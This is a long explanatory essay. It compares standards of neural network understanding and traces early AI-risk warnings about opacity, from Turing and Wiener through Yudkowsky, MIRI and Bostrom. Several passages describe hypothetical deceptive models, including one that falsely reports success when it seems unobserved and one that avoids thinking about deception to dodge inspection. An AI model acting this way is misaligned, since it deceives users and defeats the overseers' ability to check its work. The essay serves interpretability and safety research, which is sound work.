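# What standard of understanding did early warnings about neural network opacity set?

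## What it means to understand a neural network

Neural networks are the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, including language models. They are called opaque because their developers can print out every number inside one and still be unable to explain how it reaches a given output. From the 2000s onward, people worried about the risks of advanced AI warned that this opacity made neural networks a poor basis for systems that had to be safe. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of these networks, and people disagree about whether that refutes the early warnings. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as understanding a network.

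### Numbers that anyone can read

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers, which successive layers transform into an output. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by multipliers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the total (in the simplest designs, a negative total becomes zero). In a finished network, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The totals that the neurons pass on, called activations, change with every input.

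A training program, not a person, chooses a neural network's weights, starting with random ones. Then, an enormous number of times, it feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Dario Amodei contrasts the result with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. But when a language model summarises a financial document, no programmer wrote the rule it uses to choose one word over another, and anyone who looks inside finds matrices of billions of numbers.

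A neural network can be hard to understand even when every weight is available to read, because the weights are not labelled with the method they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers worked this out only afterwards.

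Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internals. It is "mechanistic" when it aims to recover the actual computation.

### Neurons, features and probes

The obvious first step is to study single neurons. In image networks, early researchers found some neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and could trace how the car detector used the wheel detectors. Most neurons in language models, however, respond to a mix of unrelated things.

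Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns inside a network that stand for something a person can name. A feature is usually a direction, meaning a particular mix of activity across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of the term in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not firmly commit to any.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five,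 arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so one active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating overlapping features. It is a second network trained to represent the first network's activity as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at once, and to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Each entry is a candidate feature that someone still has to interpret and check.

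To use a probe, researchers choose a concept in advance, collect the network's activations on inputs that do and do not involve it, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not have a detector for the concept itself. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that a probe will find a "dog detector" in a layer that has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well.

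### "It never deceives" and "we found something"

Partial insight is a true finding about some part of a network that helps with a particular task, with no claim to completeness. "This direction becomes active when the text describes a lie" would be one. The verification standard is far more demanding: understanding good enough to rule out a class of dangerous behaviour on every input. If $M$ is the network and $B$ the set of outputs that count as deception, the claim to establish is

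$$\text{for every input } x,\quad M(x) \notin B.$$

One good example is enough to show that a network contains a certain feature. Showing that a network never deceives is harder, because a single counterexample would disprove it and no number of good examples can rule one out.

Olah, who leads much of this research at the AI company Anthropic, notes that safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie", which fit poorly with machine learning's usual focus on average performance over a range of inputs. A model that is honest in 99.99 percent of test conversations has an excellent average, but at a million conversations a day it would lie in about a hundred of them, assuming those conversations resemble the tests.

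Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) makes the same distinction between asking "does X exist in the model anywhere?" and asking "what does attention head X do?" (An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another.) Hubinger thought most work on interpretability tools up to then had gone into understanding chosen parts of a model well.

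Even within mechanistic interpretability, definitions of the field set different standards of understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. A researcher who used one well-understood feature to correct a fault in a large model would have understood something in this practical sense, but would have barely begun the complete specification.

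### The proposal to list every feature

Near the end of their paper, Elhage and colleagues sketched how findings about a network's parts might support a claim about what it would never do. They wanted confidence that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". They conceded that it was unclear how to show this, but suggested that the ability to identify and list all of a network's features would be a promising tool. This would provide enumerative understanding, a complete inventory of the network's meaningful parts, with each part checked. Such an inventory is appealing partly because it would also cover dangers nobody had thought to look for.

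Superposition makes it harder to list a network's features because they overlap, and researchers must separate them without knowing how many there are. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could go through the neurons one by one.

A footnote in the paper corrects a natural misreading. Researchers might hope to go through the list and report that it contains no "deceptive behaviour" feature. That "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world has to represent its unsavoury side too; a model with no notion of deception could not follow the plot of *Othello*. The useful claim concerns what the deception features connect to. Filled in, the argument would run roughly like this:

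1. Whatever the network does, it does through circuits, which are features joined by weights.
2. The inventory contains every feature.
3. Researchers have checked every feature in the inventory and everything it connects to, and no deception feature takes part in the circuits that decide what the model tells its users.
4. Therefore the model does not deliberately deceive its users, on any input.

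The researchers' list might omit one feature, which becomes active when nobody seems to be checking the model's work and pushes the output toward a false report of success. Their checks would all remain accurate, and the model would still use the deception feature they know about only to follow stories about liars. Yet the model would deceive its users through a circuit that includes the missing feature. The researchers would have established only that no circuit made up entirely of listed features deceives anyone, which is compatible with any amount of deception through circuits that include unlisted ones.

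There is reason to doubt that a list with 99.9 percent of the features would give about 99.9 percent of the assurance, because the missing features may not be a random sample. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one, so the omissions depend on which text researchers used. Hubinger writes in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* that deception could as easily be in the parts of a model that nobody understands as in the parts they do, and that a deceptive model aware of the inspection could avoid thinking about deception very often. Even if the missing features were a random sample, the list would support only a probability, which is weaker than the claim of "never".

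The argument is easier to make about what a model knows than about how it behaves. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if a complete inventory of a model's features contained nothing related to biological weapons, the model probably could not tell anyone how to make them. The absence of a feature is enough here, so nobody has to trace what a dangerous concept connects to. But the inventory still has to be complete, which requires the network to divide into nameable units. Some doubt that it does, and *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out that doubt. Olah called the whole idea "vague" and "highly speculative" eight months after the paper appeared.

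### Proof as another route

Enumerating a network's features is one way to verify it, but a mathematical proof about its behaviour need not identify any features. In formal verification, as *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes it, engineers specify a range of inputs and the outputs that are unacceptable for that range, then try to prove that no input in the range produces an unacceptable output. For a network that steers a vehicle, the range might be every sensor reading that places an obstacle close ahead, and the unacceptable output might be a command that drives the vehicle into it.

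The trouble is cost. In a network whose neurons pass on either a positive total or zero, each neuron is in effect on or off for a given input, and *n* neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations. To map exactly which inputs break a safety condition, a program has to reason over an exponential number of these combinations, which is intractable even for small networks, according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026). The method proposed there settles for an approximate map. (Deciding whether any violation exists at all is a smaller task, though in general still a hard one.)

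In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of single-layer versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on the toy task of picking the largest of several numbers. The more they knew about how a network did the task, the less computation the proof took. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers write a program that takes in a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee on performance. Faithful explanations give tighter guarantees, so the proof also tests the explanation.

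These proofs are still about how often a network is right. A bound below 100 percent allows for failures without showing where they occur. Gross and colleagues also found that the small errors left over by their explanations compounded and had no structure to exploit, a problem that seems likely to get worse as networks grow. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability was far from being able to support proofs of anything nontrivial about a large, general system.

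Whichever route researchers take, someone must first define deception precisely. A rule like "Do not hit the obstacle" can be expressed in numbers fairly well, but deception is harder. Olah thought it might help that the worry is mainly about "deliberate" failures, but admitted having no clear idea how to define "deliberate" formally.

### Saying in advance what a system will do

The predictive standard falls between verification and partial insight. It requires understanding a system well enough to say in advance what it will do in situations unlike those already seen. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) state this standard most clearly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and test it on 270 small transformers, which they trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so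 a network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

All the networks scored at least 99 percent on familiar kinds of string, but their answers differed on unfamiliar strings like ")(". Some had learned to count brackets, some had learned to check nesting, and a few relied on the first bracket alone, a shortcut that could not be detected from their answers to familiar strings. Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention heads using only familiar strings. Networks with heads that tracked nesting violations usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers switched these heads off, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The presence of such heads was therefore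 a good predictor of whether a network would apply the rule, even though the natural explanation, that the heads helped the network apply it, was wrong.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. They found that the best predictors of whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs were features that played a causal role in producing the answer. This more closely fits the intuitive view that knowing how a model works helps predict what it will do. Their tasks are also closer to what the systems people worry about do than tasks involving strings of brackets are. It is still unsettled whether good forecasts require knowing the true mechanism, but forecasts can be scored either way.

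*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, set by a contest announced in July 2026. Entrants get access to the internals of a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem and judge whether it would also solve altered versions. In the organisers' trials on one model, a probe was right 58 percent of the time and a method based on the model's internal confidence was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's margin of error was 7.5 points, so its result was barely distinguishable from chance.

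The predictive standard is weaker than verification because a forecast can sometimes be wrong and still be useful. It is stronger than partial insight because it concerns what the whole system will do, and people can identify a real feature without learning that. Perfect prediction would match verification, since someone who could predict a model's behaviour correctly on *every* input would know whether it ever deceives.

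### One record, different verdicts

By April 2025 Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought there might be a billion or more. These features provide a great deal of partial insight. But a guarantee that the model will never deceive requires a complete list, and this one covers only about 3 percent of the estimated total. A deceptive circuit could run through any of the rest. By the predictive standard, the number of features found doesn't show understanding until someone uses them to forecast what the model will do.

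The research record alone therefore cannot settle whether the early warnings were right. The answer also depends on whether the people who gave them wanted enough understanding to verify that a system is safe, or would have accepted any helpful insight. The same research can fail the first standard and meet the second.

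## What the early warnings said, 1950 to 2017

The early warnings about neural network opacity contained up to three claims, and a person can hold one without the others. The first is a description: users or designers do not know how a network reaches its decisions. The second is a difficulty: nobody can easily make the network transparent. The third is a requirement for how much understanding, or what kind of proof, a safe system needs. Several authors never set a requirement. People who argue about the warnings today tend to treat them as a single claim that neural networks are opaque and so cannot be safe. Research that reads part of a network bears directly on the description and the difficulty.

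### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing described opacity when hardly any learning machines existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a machine that starts out like a child and learns from a teacher. He wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing did not present the teacher's ignorance as a danger or propose a way to remedy it.

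Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did set a requirement in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but pointed out that this could take much longer than the machine needs to act, and that criticism is useless once the machine has finished its task. To ward off disaster, he argued, understanding has to develop "pari passu", or in step, with performance. Under this rule, people should worry when machines improve faster than anyone's grasp of them, but the rule does not specify how much understanding of a particular machine would be enough.

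### Perfect software

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that took up the safety of machines far smarter than people. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, however far the systems improve past the human level.

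The book's opening chapter gives a verification standard only as part of an exercise in imagining perfect software, before facing any trade-offs. Yudkowsky wrote that the designers of such software would know it to be "perfectly reliable for reasons which can easily be explained to non-programmers". The software also runs in 4K of memory and has a telepathic user interface. A few pages later, Yudkowsky announces a departure "from the realms of perfection". The one firm constraint in these pages is that safety must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. That constraint applies to the AI's design and sets no standard for interpreting a network.

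### The 2008 passage, clause by clause

The best-known warning comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006) opens by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He mentions neural networks much later, while arguing that nobody can invent friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished design. AI researchers had spent decades refining techniques such as neural networks and evolutionary programming, which he thought were the wrong ones to build on.

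The passage begins with the claim that neural networks "are opaque", which it explains as meaning that "the user has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions". Taken literally, "no idea" is a very strong claim, since one true idea about how some network decides would refute it. The sentence also describes users in the present tense and does not predict what researchers might learn.

Yudkowsky then writes that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". An easy, general method for making networks transparent would have contradicted this, but partial results from years of work by specialist teams would not. He says networks are opaque because the people who developed them were not thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. That leaves open whether people who were thinking about those problems could have made more transparent networks.

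Yudkowsky then criticizes evolutionary programming, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. The resulting code does what its makers asked most of the time under the circumstances they tested, Yudkowsky argues, but may also do something else. The process "does not precisely preserve the optimization target", which is the goal the system is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky calls the technique "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI, a harsher judgment than the one on neural networks.

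Yudkowsky states a requirement only after this. Friendly AI, "as I have proposed it", needs repeated cycles of self-improvement that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target". The requirement applies to a particular design, an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself, and it addresses the complaint about evolutionary programming in almost the same words. It is also far stronger than anything in the remark about opacity, because researchers could understand a network completely and still have no assurance that its thousandth rewritten successor would have the same goals.

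The demand for precision rests on some arithmetic, which Yudkowsky spelled out in a later online discussion. Suppose each self-modification has an independent probability $p$ of warping the AI's goal. Then

$$P(\text{goal survives } n \text{ modifications}) = (1-p)^n.$$

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) imagined an AI that makes a million successive changes to its own code. If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk of altering the AI's goal, the chance that the goal stays intact is only about 37 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent requires a risk per change of about one in a hundred million. After a billion changes at one in a million, the AI would almost certainly have lost its original goal. A system that never rewrites itself does not accumulate risk in this way, so the argument for precision does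 not automatically apply to it.

In the next sentence, Yudkowsky returned to neural networks, writing that the most powerful techniques of the day have "basic incompatibilities" with the requirements of Friendly AI "as I currently see them". The passage does not explain how this relates to opacity, though a reader could reasonably infer that people who cannot find a system's goal cannot check that the goal has survived. Yudkowsky also does not state how much of a network people would have to understand, or whether understanding part of it would help.

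In the chapter's more demanding last lines, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence must cease to be "any kind of mystery whatever" and that people must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". This would rule out building a powerful AI by a process whose results surprise its makers. But the mystery he wants removed is about intelligence in general, which he compares with life, a subject Lord Kelvin thought infinitely beyond the reach of science. A biologist can understand how living things reproduce without having traced every molecule in one animal. The chapter does not settle whether AI's builders would need only a theory of intelligence or would also need to trace the detailed workings of the system they built.

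Yudkowsky's blog posts from this period mix concern about safety with a claim about what it takes to build AI. A 2007 post mocked the hope of writing programs that do arithmetic "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic". The network that learned modular addition did arithmetic in a way nobody understood until researchers worked out its method. On 7 December 2008, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky answered an imagined admirer of networks that solve problems in ways nobody understands: "that is not good. It is bad". A summary in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion page, says that progress requires people to truly understand what they are trying to make. One reader objected there that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. The reader was right about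 building AI, but the objection does not answer the claim that a builder's ignorance is bad for safety.

### The dispute over "provably friendly" AI

Yudkowsky's contemporaries argued less about opacity than about proof. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to value human happiness, partly by recognising it in people's faces. Yudkowsky asked in his chapter whether such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard read the 2006 draft and objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for AI, with one kind of neural network. He added that even simple networks can learn to tell a drawing from a face, and that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy would hardly mix them up. (The standard answer is that an AI might know the difference and still pursue the pictures.)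 Hibbard did not dispute the sentence about opacity or mention proof. This is weak evidence that one hostile and careful reader did not find the sentence remarkable.

The argument about proof began with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) recounts that Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that the aim was only to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard objected that intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a proof about them is partly a proof about the physical world.

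Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of worry was to make the theorem conditional on the hardware. If $H$ is the assumption that every transistor works as specified and $G_t$ is the AI's goal after $t$ self-modifications, the statement to prove is roughly

$$H \;\Rightarrow\; G_t = G_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Yudkowsky conceded that a burst of cosmic rays that flipped enough transistors would make $H$ false and the theorem useless. The remaining guarantee concerns the system's aims. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated it with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Inspecting Deep Blue could not have shown that it would win, but might have shown that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky wanted a standard for the process that chooses a system's outputs, comparable to the verification standard for the outputs themselves, while leaving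 the results uncertain.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, could not find any instance of Yudkowsky calling for "provably friendly" AI when writing MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). A note added a year later lists some similar phrases. In October 2008, Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. That December, he described programmers with strong insight into intelligence who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and called this "the only way I can see" to aim narrowly enough. Critics therefore had some basis for thinking he demanded proof.

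A mailing-list comment from September 2005, also in the note, explains why Yudkowsky valued proof. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, which is the property needed to avoid the $(1-p)^n$ problem. He did not value proof for certainty, since the axioms themselves might be inconsistent. He had in mind the proofs that engineers use to check processor designs, in which people choose the intermediate results and a machine verifies each step.

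Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with the institute, attacked its position in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He took the idea to be that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He accepted that the risks were real but had found no rigorous argument for that claim, and he expected people to learn about the ethics of such systems by building and studying early ones. Defenders of the institute replied in online discussions that provability was about knowing what one is doing at all, not about setting a very high standard, and one wrote that even 50 percent "would be awesome".

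Goertzel had thought proof unnecessary, but in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worried that people would obtain a proof and trust it. His first objection, which readers debated under the title *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, was that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its makers believed they had succeeded. He drew on a comment by the cryptographer Wei Dai, who feared that people would show a design to be safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in the formal definition of safety. This happens often in cryptography, even though researchers there have had decades of practice.

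Muehlhauser conceded most of this in his reply of October 2013 and used the same comparison. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could reverse a certain encryption system only by factoring a large number. People called such systems "provably secure", though nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's formal requirements had not covered. Another scheme, published in 2007 with a four-page security proof, was broken two years later because the proof contained an undetected error. Muehlhauser thought friendliness was harder to define than security because the definition involves so much philosophy, so proofs could add confidence but not guarantee anything.

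Muehlhauser still considered proof necessary, though not sufficient. "If we prove it correct, it might work", Muehlhauser wrote, but without a proof it definitely would not. A footnote adds that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AI, and that perhaps only a top layer of control would need to be simple enough for proofs. Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), from the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, recommended proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems. Both texts describe systems that engineers would design for proof from the start, and neither presents proof as a remedy for opaque networks.

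### Transparency to inspection

Two months before the reply on proof, Muehlhauser wrote about opacity itself in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013). The post summarises what he called one common view, that testing gives some confidence in a system and seeing how it works makes further checks possible. Much of the post consists of quotations, several older than the Singularity Institute. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden asked for programs to be "intelligible and explicit", so that people could keep control of them. Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that software using neural networks seemed "inscrutable", often almost by definition, and that people could know it worked but typically not exactly how.

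A 2009 quotation from Sebastian Nusser comes closer to the verification standard than anything Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks. Nusser explained that engineers in safety-related fields are suspicious of even accurate neural networks because it is not feasible to prove that the networks perform well "on all possible input combinations". He was writing about machines whose failure might injure people or damage equipment, and did not mention superintelligence. The strict standard was already ordinary engineering practice, at least as an aspiration.

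Muehlhauser quoted this with approval but asked for less. He recommended investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent, which would help incrementally. He also reported some early successes, including methods Brian Taylor had published in 2005 for extracting readable rules from networks, though he judged such methods fairly primitive. In a footnote, he cited Andrew Ng's demonstration that researchers can learn what a unit in a network responds to by finding the inputs that activate it most. Ng's example was a sparse autoencoder trained directly on images, not on another network's activity. So in 2013 Muehlhauser already knew that people could read small parts of networks, and he still warned about opacity.

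Muehlhauser's post leaves open how well the contrast between neural networks and other methods holds. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a probabilistic model with 200 nodes, but he was unsure how they would compare with 100,000 of each. Some of what people call transparency might also come from the software they use to inspect a system rather than from the system itself, in which case calling networks opaque is partly a statement about the available tools.

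Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), set two different standards in one chapter. They begin with a bank whose algorithm rejects black applicants even though the bank has hidden their race from it. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be "nearly impossible". With a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses where applicants were born or used to live. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that it will become increasingly important for algorithms to be "transparent to inspection", which they call one of many socially important properties. They do not say how transparent algorithms must be, but partial insight would be enough in this example because the auditor needs only one true finding about one factor.

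The standard rises when they turn to AI with general abilities. They want assurances from a procedure that "will not say the AI is safe unless the AI really is safe". For a procedure $V$ and an AI $A$, that is

$$V(A) = \text{safe} \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ is safe}.$$

A procedure for verifying an AI's safety may reject a safe AI, but it must never approve an unsafe one. Partial insight into the AI is not enough by itself to meet this standard. Yet in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky do not ask anyone to check the AI's behaviour in every situation. They think this is impossible for a system that works across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has met, and they expect its specific behaviour to be unpredictable even if the programmers do everything right. Instead, people must verify "what the system is trying to do". They suggest inspecting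 the AI's design to find out whether it searches for ethical solutions. They do not mention neural networks in this part of the argument, although they criticise them in the bank example.

In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced a programme that Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant designs and value learning. None of these areas is named for opacity or neural networks. Reliability included "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust the reasoning of a successor smarter than itself, which continues the 2008 concern with self-improvement. They included error tolerance because they expected flaws and wanted people to be able to correct them. They sought a mathematical theory of agents, as their later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning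 Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, makes clearer, and they set no standard for interpreting a trained network.

### Safer the more one understands

The last MIRI texts of the period are on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Arbital's *Understandability principle*, last edited in March 2017, states that the more people understand what is going on inside an AI, the more likely they are to align it. The page itself describes this principle as so broad that it may verge on "an applause light", a statement people applaud because hardly anyone could oppose it.

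Yudkowsky's own version, Arbital's *Effability principle*, is narrower. It concerns insight into the "deep structure" of an AI's thinking, and its short summary is that people are "safer the more you understand the inner structure of how your AI thinks". Under the principle, each marginal gain in insight makes success marginally more likely, but it does not specify a level of insight below which failure is certain or above which a system is safe.

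Two remarks on the page support different conclusions about whether success requires understanding. According to the first, if people still lack some basic idea about AI, the gap "may entirely doom" the effort, which would make the curve very flat until someone finds the idea. In the second, a hypothetical person trains a big system by trial and error, with no idea where its preferences are, and surrounds it with so much monitoring and so many tripwires that everything turns out well. Yudkowsky does not recommend trying this, but the story implies that someone could, in principle, succeed without understanding the system.

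The page's main example is expected utility, the division of an agent into beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes. Someone who knows this division can build a chess program with a fixed, understandable preference for winning, and let it improve its beliefs about which moves win. The insight comes first and shapes the program, whereas interpretability researchers start with a finished network whose structure nobody chose. Discovering a feature in that network clearly counts as understanding something about what goes on inside the AI. It is less clear whether it counts as insight into deep structure, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for deciding.

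### Texts against claims

The table sets each text against the three claims. A dash means that the relevant passage does not make the claim about opaque systems.

| Text | Description | Difficulty | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Teacher largely ignorant of the machine's insides | – | None |
| Wiener, 1960 | Understanding may come long after the machine acts | Understanding takes time | Understanding in step with performance; no level given |
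| Yudkowsky, 2001 | – | – | None; known perfect reliability is only an ideal |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 chapter | User has "no idea" how a network decides | Not "easily" made transparent | Goal preserved precisely through self-improvement; no standard for reading a network |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | – | – | Strong guarantees about motivation, not outcomes |
| MIRI, August 2013 | Networks are typically black boxes | Methods for reading them are primitive | More transparency helps; no threshold |
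| MIRI, October 2013 | – | – | Some proof is necessary, perhaps only for the control layer |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014, on lending | Auditors may not learn why a network rejects people | "Nearly impossible" for a complicated network | Transparent to inspection; degree unstated |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014, on general AI | Specific behaviour is unpredictable | Verifying safety becomes harder | Never approve an unsafe AI; verify its aims |
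| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | – | – | Reliable, error-tolerant designs; no standard for networks |
| Arbital, 2017 | – | – | More insight is safer; no threshold |

The strictest requirements mostly come from texts that don't mention neural networks, while the texts that describe networks as opaque tend to ask for transparency without specifying how much. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter comes closest to combining a strict requirement with a concern about opacity, because it lists opacity among the reasons to avoid building Friendly AI on existing techniques. Readers who quote it as a demand for verified networks are combining it with Yudkowsky's other writing, including much blunter statements from 2021 on.

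### What critics disputed at the time

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting in which Yudkowsky had to say which parts of an AI people needed to understand. Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also took part, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei agreed that people could not understand exactly what a perceptual system was doing internally, but he disputed that they needed to, since he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous.

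Yudkowsky mostly agreed. On this account, parts of an AI can be opaque if they do not determine its goals. A vision module with learned parameters would be acceptable inside a Friendly AI if people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no policy decisions. "All the statistical machine learning stuff, fine", Yudkowsky said of the algorithms of the day. Yudkowsky worried about components that choose actions, more about those that control self-modification, and also about algorithms of that day running on a computer the size of the moon.

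Steinhardt then asked about statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky trusted them within limits. After 1,000 successful draws from one unchanging barrel, he accepted that the next has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. (A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives one in 1,002.) But he thought the guarantee would no longer hold if a system became superintelligent, because that would change the barrel. He would gladly have taken a 99.999 percent chance of success, but did not believe that testing could deliver even 90 percent. Muehlhauser compared the right approach to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Both wanted very high confidence from several methods at once, but did not ask for a complete account of every part.

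*Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017), by Bayesian Investor, objects to the phrase "impossible to find out even in principle", which the blog Slate Star Codex had used about a future prisoner denied parole by an algorithm. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used nearly the same words about a rejected loan.) A network's decision always has an exact explanation, a weighted sum that may run to a thousand terms. Bayesian Investor compares this to the tax code, which is hard to understand because it is complicated and because the people who wrote it had other priorities. People who reject such explanations want more, such as an account that fits in working memory or contains no arbitrary-looking numbers. Meeting some of these demands may be at least as hard as building human-level AI.

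This is a valid correction to "in principle", but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, which was only that making networks transparent would not be easy. Bayesian Investor also concedes that the parole network might be unfair and that people could not be confident either way. A commenter replied that people would trust a mind with alien concepts much less than a human one, even if both were equally clear, and linked to the effability page, describing it as just written to explain "what kind of understandability is being hoped-for and why".

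In May 2017, Matt Scherer accepted that deep learning systems are opaque and asked how to live with that. His *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) compares them with medicines, which people also use without fully understanding them. Regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, even when nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. This evidence is useful as long as future patients resemble the people in the trials. The comparison with AI depends on a similar assumption, which Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent system to break.

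## The view that the warnings required verification and still stand

Yudkowsky's defence of the early warnings starts with his doubt that evidence from today's systems will carry over to an AI much smarter than its makers. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold that the warnings were always about that kind of AI. On this view, researchers could learn to read much of today's networks and still lack the understanding the warnings called for, because they would not know whether a smarter successor would kill people.

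### Why one fault could be enough

Yudkowsky (2022) made the fullest version of this case in *AGI ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI means AI with abilities at least roughly as broad as a person's. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". People can experiment freely on weak systems because failures there do little harm, but once a system could kill everyone, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn from it. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

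Several points on the list fit together into an argument about why people would need to see inside such a system:

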